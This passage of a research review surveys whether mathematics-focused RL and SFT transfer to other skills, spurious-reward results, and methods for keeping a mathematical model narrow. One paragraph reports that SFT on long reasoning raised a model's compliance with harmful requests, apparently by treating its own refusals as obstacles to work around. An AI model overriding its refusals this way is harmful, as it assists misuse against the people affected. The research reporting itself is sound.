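Ren and colleagues also compared how well these two models predicted the words in 11 long training solutions. The larger model's advantage was often greatest on words that mark a change of direction, such as "alternatively", "wait" and "check". Huan and colleagues had interpreted a surge in the same kind of words as a sign that SFT changes a model unnecessarily. The two interpretations are compatible, since stopping to reconsider can help a model solve a geometry problem but can also spoil a simple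 task like writing a short email.

More backtracking doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "let me recheck" in LiveCodeBench responses during SFT on long mathematics solutions. As scores recovered from their early dip, phrases associated with backtracking became much more common in correct responses. Accuracy then rose further, from 37% to 55% by the end of training, while the frequency of these phrases fell by more than half. At the end, phrases associated with checking were more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. These are correlations, and problem difficulty could explain them, because a model may backtrack more and check less when it is failing to solve a problem.

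SFT on long mathematics solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because a habit of persisting carried over. The share of harmful requests that the 14-billion-parameter model fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7% when the solutions included thinking, but only to 23.3% when they did not. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work around obstacles and treated its own tendency to refuse as another one. The comparison shows that the thinking caused most of the increase, but their explanation of how is a hypothesis.

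### From puzzles to mathematics

Countdown still involves arithmetic. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) instead used grid-based logic puzzles, such as joining islands with bridges. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, that had received instruction training but no RL. They trained it with SFT on correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek model, then with RL using GSPO, a relative of GRPO that they found more stable for very long responses. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

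They tested the model on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad-level problems, and on AIME 2025. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, Pass@32 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16 | 9.4 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23 | 27.0 |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | 2.8 | 29 | 29.6 |
| After RL with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36 | 28.5 |

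Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came from SFT, which nearly tripled the AIME score. RL added less than 3 points on AIME and almost nothing on OlymMATH-Hard, although the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts kept rising.

The team trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning as calculating, checking, backtracking, proposing a hypothesis and so on. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model almost never backtracked or proposed hypotheses. After SFT on puzzles, it checked its work about four times and proposed about two hypotheses per response, so these habits carried over from puzzles to mathematics.

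Ordinary RL then made calculation and checking more common, and the longest unbroken run of such steps doubled on average. But hypotheses fell by about 70% and backtracking by about 80%, even as the model solved more problems. So RL can't transfer simply by strengthening every useful habit. Maniparambil and colleagues think the model's first approach usually worked on familiar puzzles, so RL favoured carrying it through over looking for another.

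To counter this, they added a bonus for correct attempts containing tokens that had low probability under the pre-RL model. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, the use of hypotheses partly recovered, and Pass@32 rose from 29% to 36%. The bonus was the only planned difference between the two RL runs, so the comparison tests its causal effect, though with only one run of each.

This result is much weaker evidence that backtracking caused the gain. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other RL model did not, but failed on 9 that the other model solved, and that difference could easily be chance. It made 24 successful attempts on those 16 problems, and only 3 contained the recovery patterns the team was looking for. The team also picked the checkpoint with the best mathematics results, which tends to inflate its score. They describe their analysis of habits as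 a diagnostic tool, not causal proof.

Transfer also seems to be stronger from puzzles to mathematics than from mathematics to puzzles. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), RL in any of four domains raised the MATH500 score of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 20 points, but the model's logic and puzzle scores hardly changed after training in other domains. If training on mathematics strengthened habits that were equally useful everywhere, puzzle scores should have risen too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar imbalance with their Guru data, so a habit may help only where the model already has enough relevant knowledge to use it.

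### Skills and shared components

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* tests skills separately. Its benchmark covers calculation, listing all possible cases, following a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding an error in a solution. A problem about a block on a spring, for example, requires recalling the law of energy conservation, working out how the block moves, calculating its speed, and checking the units.

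Results across these skills were more even after RL on mathematics than after SFT. In a 4-billion-parameter model, for example, SFT roughly tripled the score for finding errors on mathematics tasks but lowered the scores for listing cases and following a process to below the base model's. Results were more even after SFT on long solutions than on short ones, which suggests that the content of the solutions matters as well as the training method.

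The finding is correlational, since no experiment tested whether making a model's skills more even improves transfer. The 14-billion-parameter models in the analysis also come from Huan and colleagues, so the finding isn't independent support for their work.

The researchers also analyzed the 4-billion-parameter models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. In a middle layer, both SFT and RL increased the share of features associated with recalling facts and finding errors, while the share associated with calculation changed little. By this measure, the two methods had similar effects, even though they produced models with different skill profiles.

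*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that different subjects share parts of the network. The researchers identified internal components that contribute to a model's reasoning on MATH500. Intervening on those components was also effective on school-level word problems, HumanEval programming problems and commonsense questions.

These interventions are causal evidence that the same components help produce answers in several subjects. They don't show that RL on mathematics improves those components, but if training changes them, the effects are unlikely to be limited to mathematics.

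## Whether training adds ability or brings out what was there

RL on mathematics might teach a model to do things it could not do before, or it might only elicit existing abilities, making the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

If RL only brings out abilities a model already has, then a mathematics-trained model's abilities outside mathematics come from pretraining. A model that programs better after RL on mathematics would have learned to program from the code in its pretraining text, and RL on another subject might have brought out that ability just as well. If RL adds ability, training on mathematics contributes something the pretrained model lacked.

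Elicitation can still make a large practical difference, especially in agentic tasks, where mistakes accumulate over many steps.

### Hundreds of tries at the same problem

Single-try accuracy rises whether RL adds ability or brings out what was there, so it can't distinguish the two. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* tries, is more useful when *k* is large. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 tries and RL raises its accuracy to 50%, the base model could already solve it. A model with new abilities should solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries.

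Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by RL on mathematics, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. The RL models were ahead with few tries, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. They saw the same pattern in models trained on programming and on problems with images.

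They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Training steps | Training problems, Pass@1 | Training problems, Pass@256 | New problems, Pass@1 | New problems, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

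Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the share that the model could solve at all declined slightly. On new problems, most of the decline in that share came after step 150, when accuracy had nearly stopped rising. By step 450 the model had been through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, so some of the decline may come from overtraining on a small set.

Three further checks support elicitation. On AIME 2024, a SimpleRL model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 plus four more. On two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL model's responses, and those responses resembled the ones the base model was most likely to generate. They also made the RL model's output as varied as the base model's by sampling tokens more randomly, but it still fell behind the base model at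 large *k*, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

A distilled model did better than its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns it learned from a stronger model.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that RL changed which outputs a model tended to produce without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

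### Lucky guesses

With enough tries, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Luck is a far bigger problem on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, where each question has four options and 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's Pass@16 on GPQA from 91.1% to 84.5% but raised its accuracy by 9 points. Random guessing would beat both Pass@16 scores, so the base model's higher score probably reflects more varied answers rather than wider knowledge of science.

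Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model almost always failed, they found at least one sound solution. They also removed AIME problems whose answers a model could guess without reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, they could judge six, and five of those had a sound solution.

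Their standard was not very strict, however. One response they print as correct is to a problem about the 900 residents of a town, who own various combinations of four things. The base model sets up the right equation and reaches the right answer, 73, but only because two mistakes cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. In their own RL run, the share of correct answers reached by correct reasoning rose from the first steps of training. Ordinary Pass@k does not measure this improvement, so it makes the base model look closer to the RL model than it is.

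Lucky guesses can't fully explain why base models catch up, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. But the loss of coverage at large *k* may not be inevitable. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcing only correct attempts raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k at large *k*, whereas only penalising wrong attempts improved Pass@k. The penalties moved probability from wrong steps to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, so even this wider coverage drew on what the model had already learned.

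### Rewards that teach nothing

A more surprising argument for elicitation comes from RL with useless rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and changed only what earned the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500 and gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
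| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Coin tosses contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. A different prompt might therefore have produced much of the gain that came from random rewards.

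The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. Rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers worked clearly better. The results also depended on the model family, as Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

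Random rewards have a consistent effect, which is surprising because they should push each habit up as often as down. In a 2026 revision, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Many runs update the model several times on one batch of attempts, and clipping stops those updates from reinforcing a token further once its probability has risen by about 20%. A token with a probability of 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but one at 90% never reaches it, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, so random rewards end up strengthening whatever the model already tends to do.

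Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, even when it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After RL with useless rewards, more than 90% of responses contained code. This shift can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. If each kind of response had stayed as accurate as before, moving from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 percentage points, and moving to 100% less than 12.

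*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists two rival explanations, one of which is that the model saw the test problems in pretraining (contamination). Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea and hypothesizes that useless rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

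The other explanation is that strong models of any family improve under random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly supports this. According to its analysis, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

Two other studies suggest that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model improved with useless rewards on two kinds of logic task, although it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and rewarded its responses by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Qwen and Llama models behaved in the same way.

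None of these studies measured transfer from mathematics to other subjects, but they are relevant to most of the experiments that did, because those used Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points, its programming score might also rise after RL on mathematics for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. A run with random rewards would test this, and would be a stricter control than the chat prompts that Yin and colleagues used.

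### Problems that only the trained model solves

Other teams have found RL models that stay ahead of their starting models even at large *k*. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their 7-billion-parameter AceReason model with the distilled model it came from. On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, the RL model led by about 10 points at every *k* from 1 to 1,024. It also solved 23 problems on which the distilled model had failed all 64 attempts.

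This is good evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, because correct programs are hard to guess. But it is poor evidence that training on mathematics did so, because the 10-point lead at a single try matches that of the finished model, which had also trained on programming. After training on mathematics alone, the model led by only 3.5 points.

The same caution applies to the Guru models. On AIME, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its RL version at 64 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never did. Both RL models solved many Zebra puzzles that their base models could not, but the RL models had been trained on such puzzles, so this isn't transfer from mathematics. The team also found that more random sampling improved the RL models' Pass@k at large *k*, and advises against treating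 Pass@k as a model's true limit.

Much longer training may matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues report that prolonged RL led to strategies that the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues' summary, this happened mostly in areas where the base model struggled. Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink as training went on, but they trained on a small set of mathematics problems, two thirds of which the base model could already solve.

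The most relevant evidence comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Gemma models on mathematics alone and drew 1,024 responses per problem on several other tests. One was BoxNet, in which the model must write a plan for moving coloured boxes from square to square until each reaches its target. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen Pass@1 | Qwen Pass@1024 | Gemma Pass@1 | Gemma Pass@1024 |
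|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The changes in AIME coverage are too small to support either side. For Qwen, each change comes from two problems. Of the two AIME 2024 problems that the model no longer solved after RL, the base model had solved one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, about as often as blind guessing would. On CodeContests, the model became more accurate, but the number of problems it could solve at all hardly changed (238 of 377 before and 240 after), as would be expected if RL brought out ability that was already there.

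On BoxNet, by contrast, both models solved more of the 100 problems at least once after training on mathematics. Qwen rose from 34 to 51, and Gemma rose from 16 to 30 while still solving all of its original 16. Answer format is less likely to explain these gains than gains in single-attempt scores, because a model that writes a usable plan only once in 20 tries still produces about 50 usable plans in 1,024 attempts.

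In one problem, Gemma had to deliver a red, a blue and a green box, moving the blue one to a neighbouring square first. It failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 afterwards. The researchers compared one response from before RL with one from after. Both plans were in the right format, but the earlier one delivered only the red box, while the later one delivered all three and included the extra move for the blue box.

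Gemma still became less accurate on BoxNet overall. It gained 1,011 correct responses on the 14 newly solved problems, with three quarters of those responses on that one problem, and lost 2,819 on the 16 it could already solve. Pass@1 alone would show the decline in this kind of planning after mathematics training, but not the newly solved problems.

### Fewer methods, and some that had not appeared before

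A model may solve a new problem with a method it already had. Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model used fewer methods, or "reasoning routes", per question after RL on mathematics. But 12.7% of its responses (487 of 3,840) used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

Sixteen responses are too few to show that a route is new. A route that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from a set of 16 responses 44% of the time. A second set of 16 from the base model would also contain some routes missing from the first, so the 12.7% means little without that comparison.

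The clearest single case is the text-search problem, where binary search appeared in none of the 16 responses before RL and 11 of 16 after. But the base model could have been using binary search as often as one time in six and still, by chance, have shown none in 16 responses. The count is therefore good evidence that RL changes how often a model uses each method, but it doesn't establish whether RL creates new ones.

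### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

The theory that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used to compare RL with SFT also implies that RL can widen or narrow a model's coverage without creating any new strategies. In the theory, the model picks a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. Its chance of success is the chance of picking a strategy that works, multiplied by the chance of carrying it out correctly.

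On a training problem, RL balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a number, β. Once the model carries out its strategies reliably, the best trade-off multiplies the probability of every strategy that works by e^(1/β), then scales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The strategies that work therefore keep their proportions to one another.

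The change spreads to a new problem according to how similar the network's representations of the two problems are. Each training problem gets a weight for its similarity to the new one. A strategy's support is the sum of the weights of the training problems that it solves. On the new problem:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(support / β)

As β shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the strategies with the most support. If several are tied, they keep the relative proportions they had in the base model.

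Suppose that on some new task the base model breaks the problem into parts (decomposition) 20% of the time, recalls a fact 50% of the time and searches through possibilities 30% of the time. The mathematics problems support decomposition and search equally, with a support of 1 each, and give recall none. The probabilities, in per cent, become:

| | Decomposition | Recall | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
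| Base model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| RL, β = 0.5 | 35.2 | 11.9 | 52.8 |
| RL, β = 0.2 | 39.7 | 0.7 | 59.6 |
| RL, β close to 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| SFT on solutions that only search | 0 | 0 | 100 |

RL raises the chance of choosing the right strategy from 0.2 to 0.4 when the task needs decomposition, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0 when the task needs recall. SFT on search alone reduces both chances to 0. The same training on mathematics can therefore help with one task and harm another. It can also have the opposite effect on a base model with different habits, and Qwen and Gemma got opposite results on many tests.

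The theory also fits the mixed results at large *k*. Suppose a problem has only one working strategy, which the base model picks 0.05% of the time and always carries out correctly. The model's Pass@1024 is then 40%. If RL removes most of the competing strategies and the model now picks the working one 0.5% of the time, Pass@1024 rises to 99%, although the model has learned no new strategy. If RL removes the working strategy instead, Pass@1024 falls to zero. Coverage should therefore grow most on tests like BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds, and shrink where RL removes strategies that some problems need.

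### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, each of which the base model already gives some probability, so RL can't discover a new one. The proof shows that coverage can widen without discovery, so a higher Pass@k doesn't by itself show that a model has discovered a strategy. Because the theory rules out discovery by assumption, the proof can't establish that real models never discover strategies.

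The theory also keeps the network's representations of problems fixed and trains only the choices that depend on them. Real RL adjusts the whole network, so it could change which problems the model treats as similar. Its assumption that training problems share no features is unrealistic for tens of thousands of competition problems, although Cheng, Huang and colleagues say that a somewhat weaker condition is enough.

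The results for RL depend on a penalty that is tiny but not zero. Without any penalty, the model in the theory collapses onto whichever working strategy it was most likely to use at the start. If that was search, its use of decomposition would fall to zero and RL would end up where SFT on search did. Many real runs have no penalty, including those of Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA and of Cheng, Hao and colleagues, although they stop long before the collapse is complete. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty to their training, accuracy stayed about the same but Pass@128 was much lower, which conflicts with the idea that a small penalty preserves variety.

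The theory predicts scores on a new task from changes in strategy by assuming that RL doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on that task. The BoxNet problem with three boxes casts doubt on this assumption. Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts at it before RL, so its original success rate was very probably below 0.3%, and RL raised it to 73%. If only the choice of strategy changed, RL must have discarded strategies that made up at least 99.6% of Gemma's original choices. That is possible if Gemma had one bad habit that mathematics training removed. It seems at least as likely that Gemma also got better at carrying out a plan, by keeping track of three goals and a required intermediate move, although the mathematics problems involved no boxes. The theory doesn't account for that kind of improvement.

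## What the results mean for keeping a mathematical system narrow

A mathematical system can be narrow in its training, its abilities or its permissions. Its training is narrow if the last stage used only mathematics problems, as in most of the RL experiments. Its abilities are narrow if it can solve those problems but can't, say, repair a program or operate a website. Its permissions are narrow if the people running it give it only mathematics problems and no tools.

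A system can be narrow in its training, its permissions or its abilities, and being narrow in one way doesn't make it narrow in the others. When Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with RL on mathematics, it also became better at programming. A general chatbot behind a web form that accepts only algebra has narrow permissions but broad abilities. If someone copies the chatbot's parameters and runs it without the form, that restriction is gone. Only narrow abilities would still limit a copy, and retraining by its new owner might remove that limit too.

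### Why mathematics-only training leaves a model broad

Strong mathematical models usually start out as general ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models at mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL on mathematics tends to leave such abilities in place.

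Those two facts show that narrow training doesn't produce narrow abilities. If a model could write programs before RL, and RL didn't remove that ability, it can still write programs afterwards, even without positive transfer. Where positive transfer does occur, it broadens the model's abilities further, and some of the habits it strengthens, such as checking a result, are also useful in agentic tasks.

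Whether RL adds abilities or elicits existing ones is disputed, but in either case a developer who doesn't want a model to program has to remove the ability or stop it from forming.

Mathematics training can also make models worse at other tasks. It made one Llama model worse at short programs, mid-sized Qwen models worse at Zebra puzzles, and another model more likely to invent tools. Most controlled studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they disagree about the effect of size. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models gained more outside mathematics, but Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer to programming or science at any size up to 72 billion parameters.

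These experiments also started from general base models, which were already broad, so they can't show whether a model that had read no code would learn to program from mathematics.

### Leaving subjects out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject is to remove that subject from its pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, then tested them on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

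Their filter searches every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". If a document contains at least two of them, a small classifier decides whether to remove it. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every such document, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the biology questions, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

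The team then tried to teach the missing subject back, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. This resistance is modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training text. They expect the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge to be a shortage of good training data, since one comparable data set and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But anyone can download huge amounts of code, so filtering it out of pretraining would probably give less lasting protection.

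Filtering whole documents can also miss short passages on an unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents. A mathematics article might likewise contain a few lines of Python. They use a classifier to mark individual tokens that belong to an unwanted subject, then either ignore those tokens in training or hide them from the model.

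Rathi and Radford used this method to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. On medical exams the token-filtered model scored around chance, and its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though these models are still small.

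Programming is harder to classify than biology and medicine, which consist largely of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. A filter could remove the syntax and function names a programmer needs, but a programmer also needs to break a task into parts and check special cases, and a model can practise both in mathematics. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which presents 133 billion tokens of mathematical web text, lends some support to this by citing earlier work in which pretraining on mathematics or code also improved general knowledge and reasoning.

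A filtered model can also use information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a biology question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A mathematical model that was never trained on a programming language might similarly make some use of a manual for that language.

The closest thing to a purely mathematical language model is Limite 1B, from the company Paradigma. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (*Limite 1B*, 2026) trained it from scratch on 237 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. It has about a billion parameters but scores 94% on AIME 2026, and the models that match it used ten to a thousand times as much training computation. Outside mathematics, it may misunderstand a request or replace it with a loosely related mathematics problem.

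Limite shows that a model can become excellent at competition mathematics without a broad education. It is less clear how narrow its abilities are, because the seven reported tests are all mathematical. Filtered web pages make up 35% of its corpus, because Prignano and colleagues wanted it to understand problems in many styles of writing. They also gave it only light training in following instructions, so it may have abilities that it doesn't yet show on request. The specialisation also limits its mathematics, since they warn that it may struggle with formal proofs and with knowledge of the research literature.

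Some skills may be nearly impossible to learn in isolation. Michaud and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial task in which a small network reads a string of ones and zeros. In the hard version, it must decide whether 16 particular positions contain an odd number of ones. Four easier versions each use only four of those positions. When trained on all five versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, but none did when trained on the hard version alone. The networks probably learned the easy parts first and then combined them.

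Michaud and colleagues call this task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. Limite's results suggest that competition mathematics doesn't need broad training text either, at least when other models have written much of the training material.

### AlphaProof and the general models around it

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is narrow because all it can do is write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the current state of a proof, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. The network then proposes tactics, which are short commands that advance the proof. A search program tries them in Lean and continues from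 the most promising resulting states. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on each.

Its pretraining text was much narrower than a chatbot's, but it was not purely mathematical. The network went through roughly 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics about 50 times. The developers included code to teach it logical structure and programming syntax. They then used SFT on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, a library of human-written proofs, followed by RL on about 80 million formal problems.

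AlphaProof stays narrow largely because of its interface. As long as its operators seal off the environment in which Lean runs, the system can't send an email or edit a website, whatever its network has learned. But the network was trained on a great deal of code. It has also had far more practice at taking actions than a model that only writes solutions, because it repeatedly chooses a step, receives the result and chooses again. Hubert and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, so it isn't known how easily someone could retrain the network to write ordinary software.

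This narrow prover also relied on general models. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about a million problems from ordinary language into the 80 million formal ones. This took about 100,000 days of processor time, compared with 80,000 for the main RL stage. For olympiad problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini used Python to suggest hundreds of possible answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted. Gemini also wrote variations on each hard problem for AlphaProof to practise on.

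A developer could keep the general models away from the finished prover, but the prover would then lose some of its performance. With 12 hours of processor time per problem and no practice on variations, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of a set of past olympiad problems. With the most practice, it solved 58.3%. Users also have to state each problem in Lean, and the system is much weaker in some fields than others. Even with the most practice, it solved about 76% of the number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

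### Taking abilities away

Most developers start from an existing general model, so to make it narrow they would have to remove abilities it already has. Mathematics training sometimes appears to do this by accident. A short period of SFT on another model's solutions can sharply lower scores in programming and instruction following, and a developer might hope to cause this forgetting on purpose.

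The dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw during SFT would make this unreliable. They repeated their run on Qwen3-14B-Base with three random seeds. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Training steps | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 40.8 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 69.5 | 45.4 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 58.2 |
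| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 74.2 | 68.4 |

After 20 steps, the model seemed to have lost more than half of its programming ability. After another 20 steps, which used only about 5,000 mathematics solutions and no retraining on programming, it programmed slightly better than at the start. At the low point, its average response on MMLU-Pro had grown from under 1,000 tokens to about 27,000, so it was probably often reaching its length limit before it could answer. The model still had the knowledge at step 20, so it would have been wrong to conclude then that it had become narrow.

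Losses can last longer when the training solutions are poor, as with NuminaMath, but those solutions also made the model worse at mathematics.

Unlearning methods remove abilities deliberately, usually by training a finished model to handle an unwanted subject badly while preserving the rest. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared one such method, RMU, with several that act during pretraining. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology in different ways. Then they measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did:

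| How the developers removed biology | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to removable parameters | 92 million |

The method in the last row, which is their own, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on articles labelled as biology changes only that part. During training on articles labelled as acceptable, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled articles can change the whole network, but the biology among them mostly changes the reserved part, so labelling mistakes do less harm than they would with a filter. The method slows training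 on other subjects by about 6%.

Separating programming from mathematics would probably be harder than separating biology from the rest of an encyclopedia. *From Outcome to Representation* found internal components that contribute to both mathematics and programming, so deleting the components a model uses for one could damage the other.

Michaud and colleagues ran into this difficulty even in small networks. They trained networks on two groups of artificial tasks, then pruned them to keep only one group, deleting as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task. In many networks, a little more training then also brought back some performance on the unwanted task, though the outcome varied a lot between networks. Pruning worked better after extra training that pushed unneeded neurons towards zero, and in one example this removed the unwanted task robustly.

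Another option is distillation, which here means training a new network to imitate a general model on mathematics alone. The new network starts with no abilities, so it need not inherit the general model's other abilities. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that distillation can remove abilities robustly, but only in models with up to 500 million parameters and against at most 500 steps of retraining. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning produced better small specialised models than distillation. A developer may therefore have to choose between keeping more mathematical skill and removing more of the unwanted abilities.

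### Withholding tools and practice

The easiest restriction is not to connect the model to any tools. A model that only receives a problem and returns text can't run a program or click a button. This doesn't affect the model's mathematics unless it needs a calculator, but the restriction applies only to copies that the developer controls. Anyone else with a copy can write software that connects it to tools, without changing the model.

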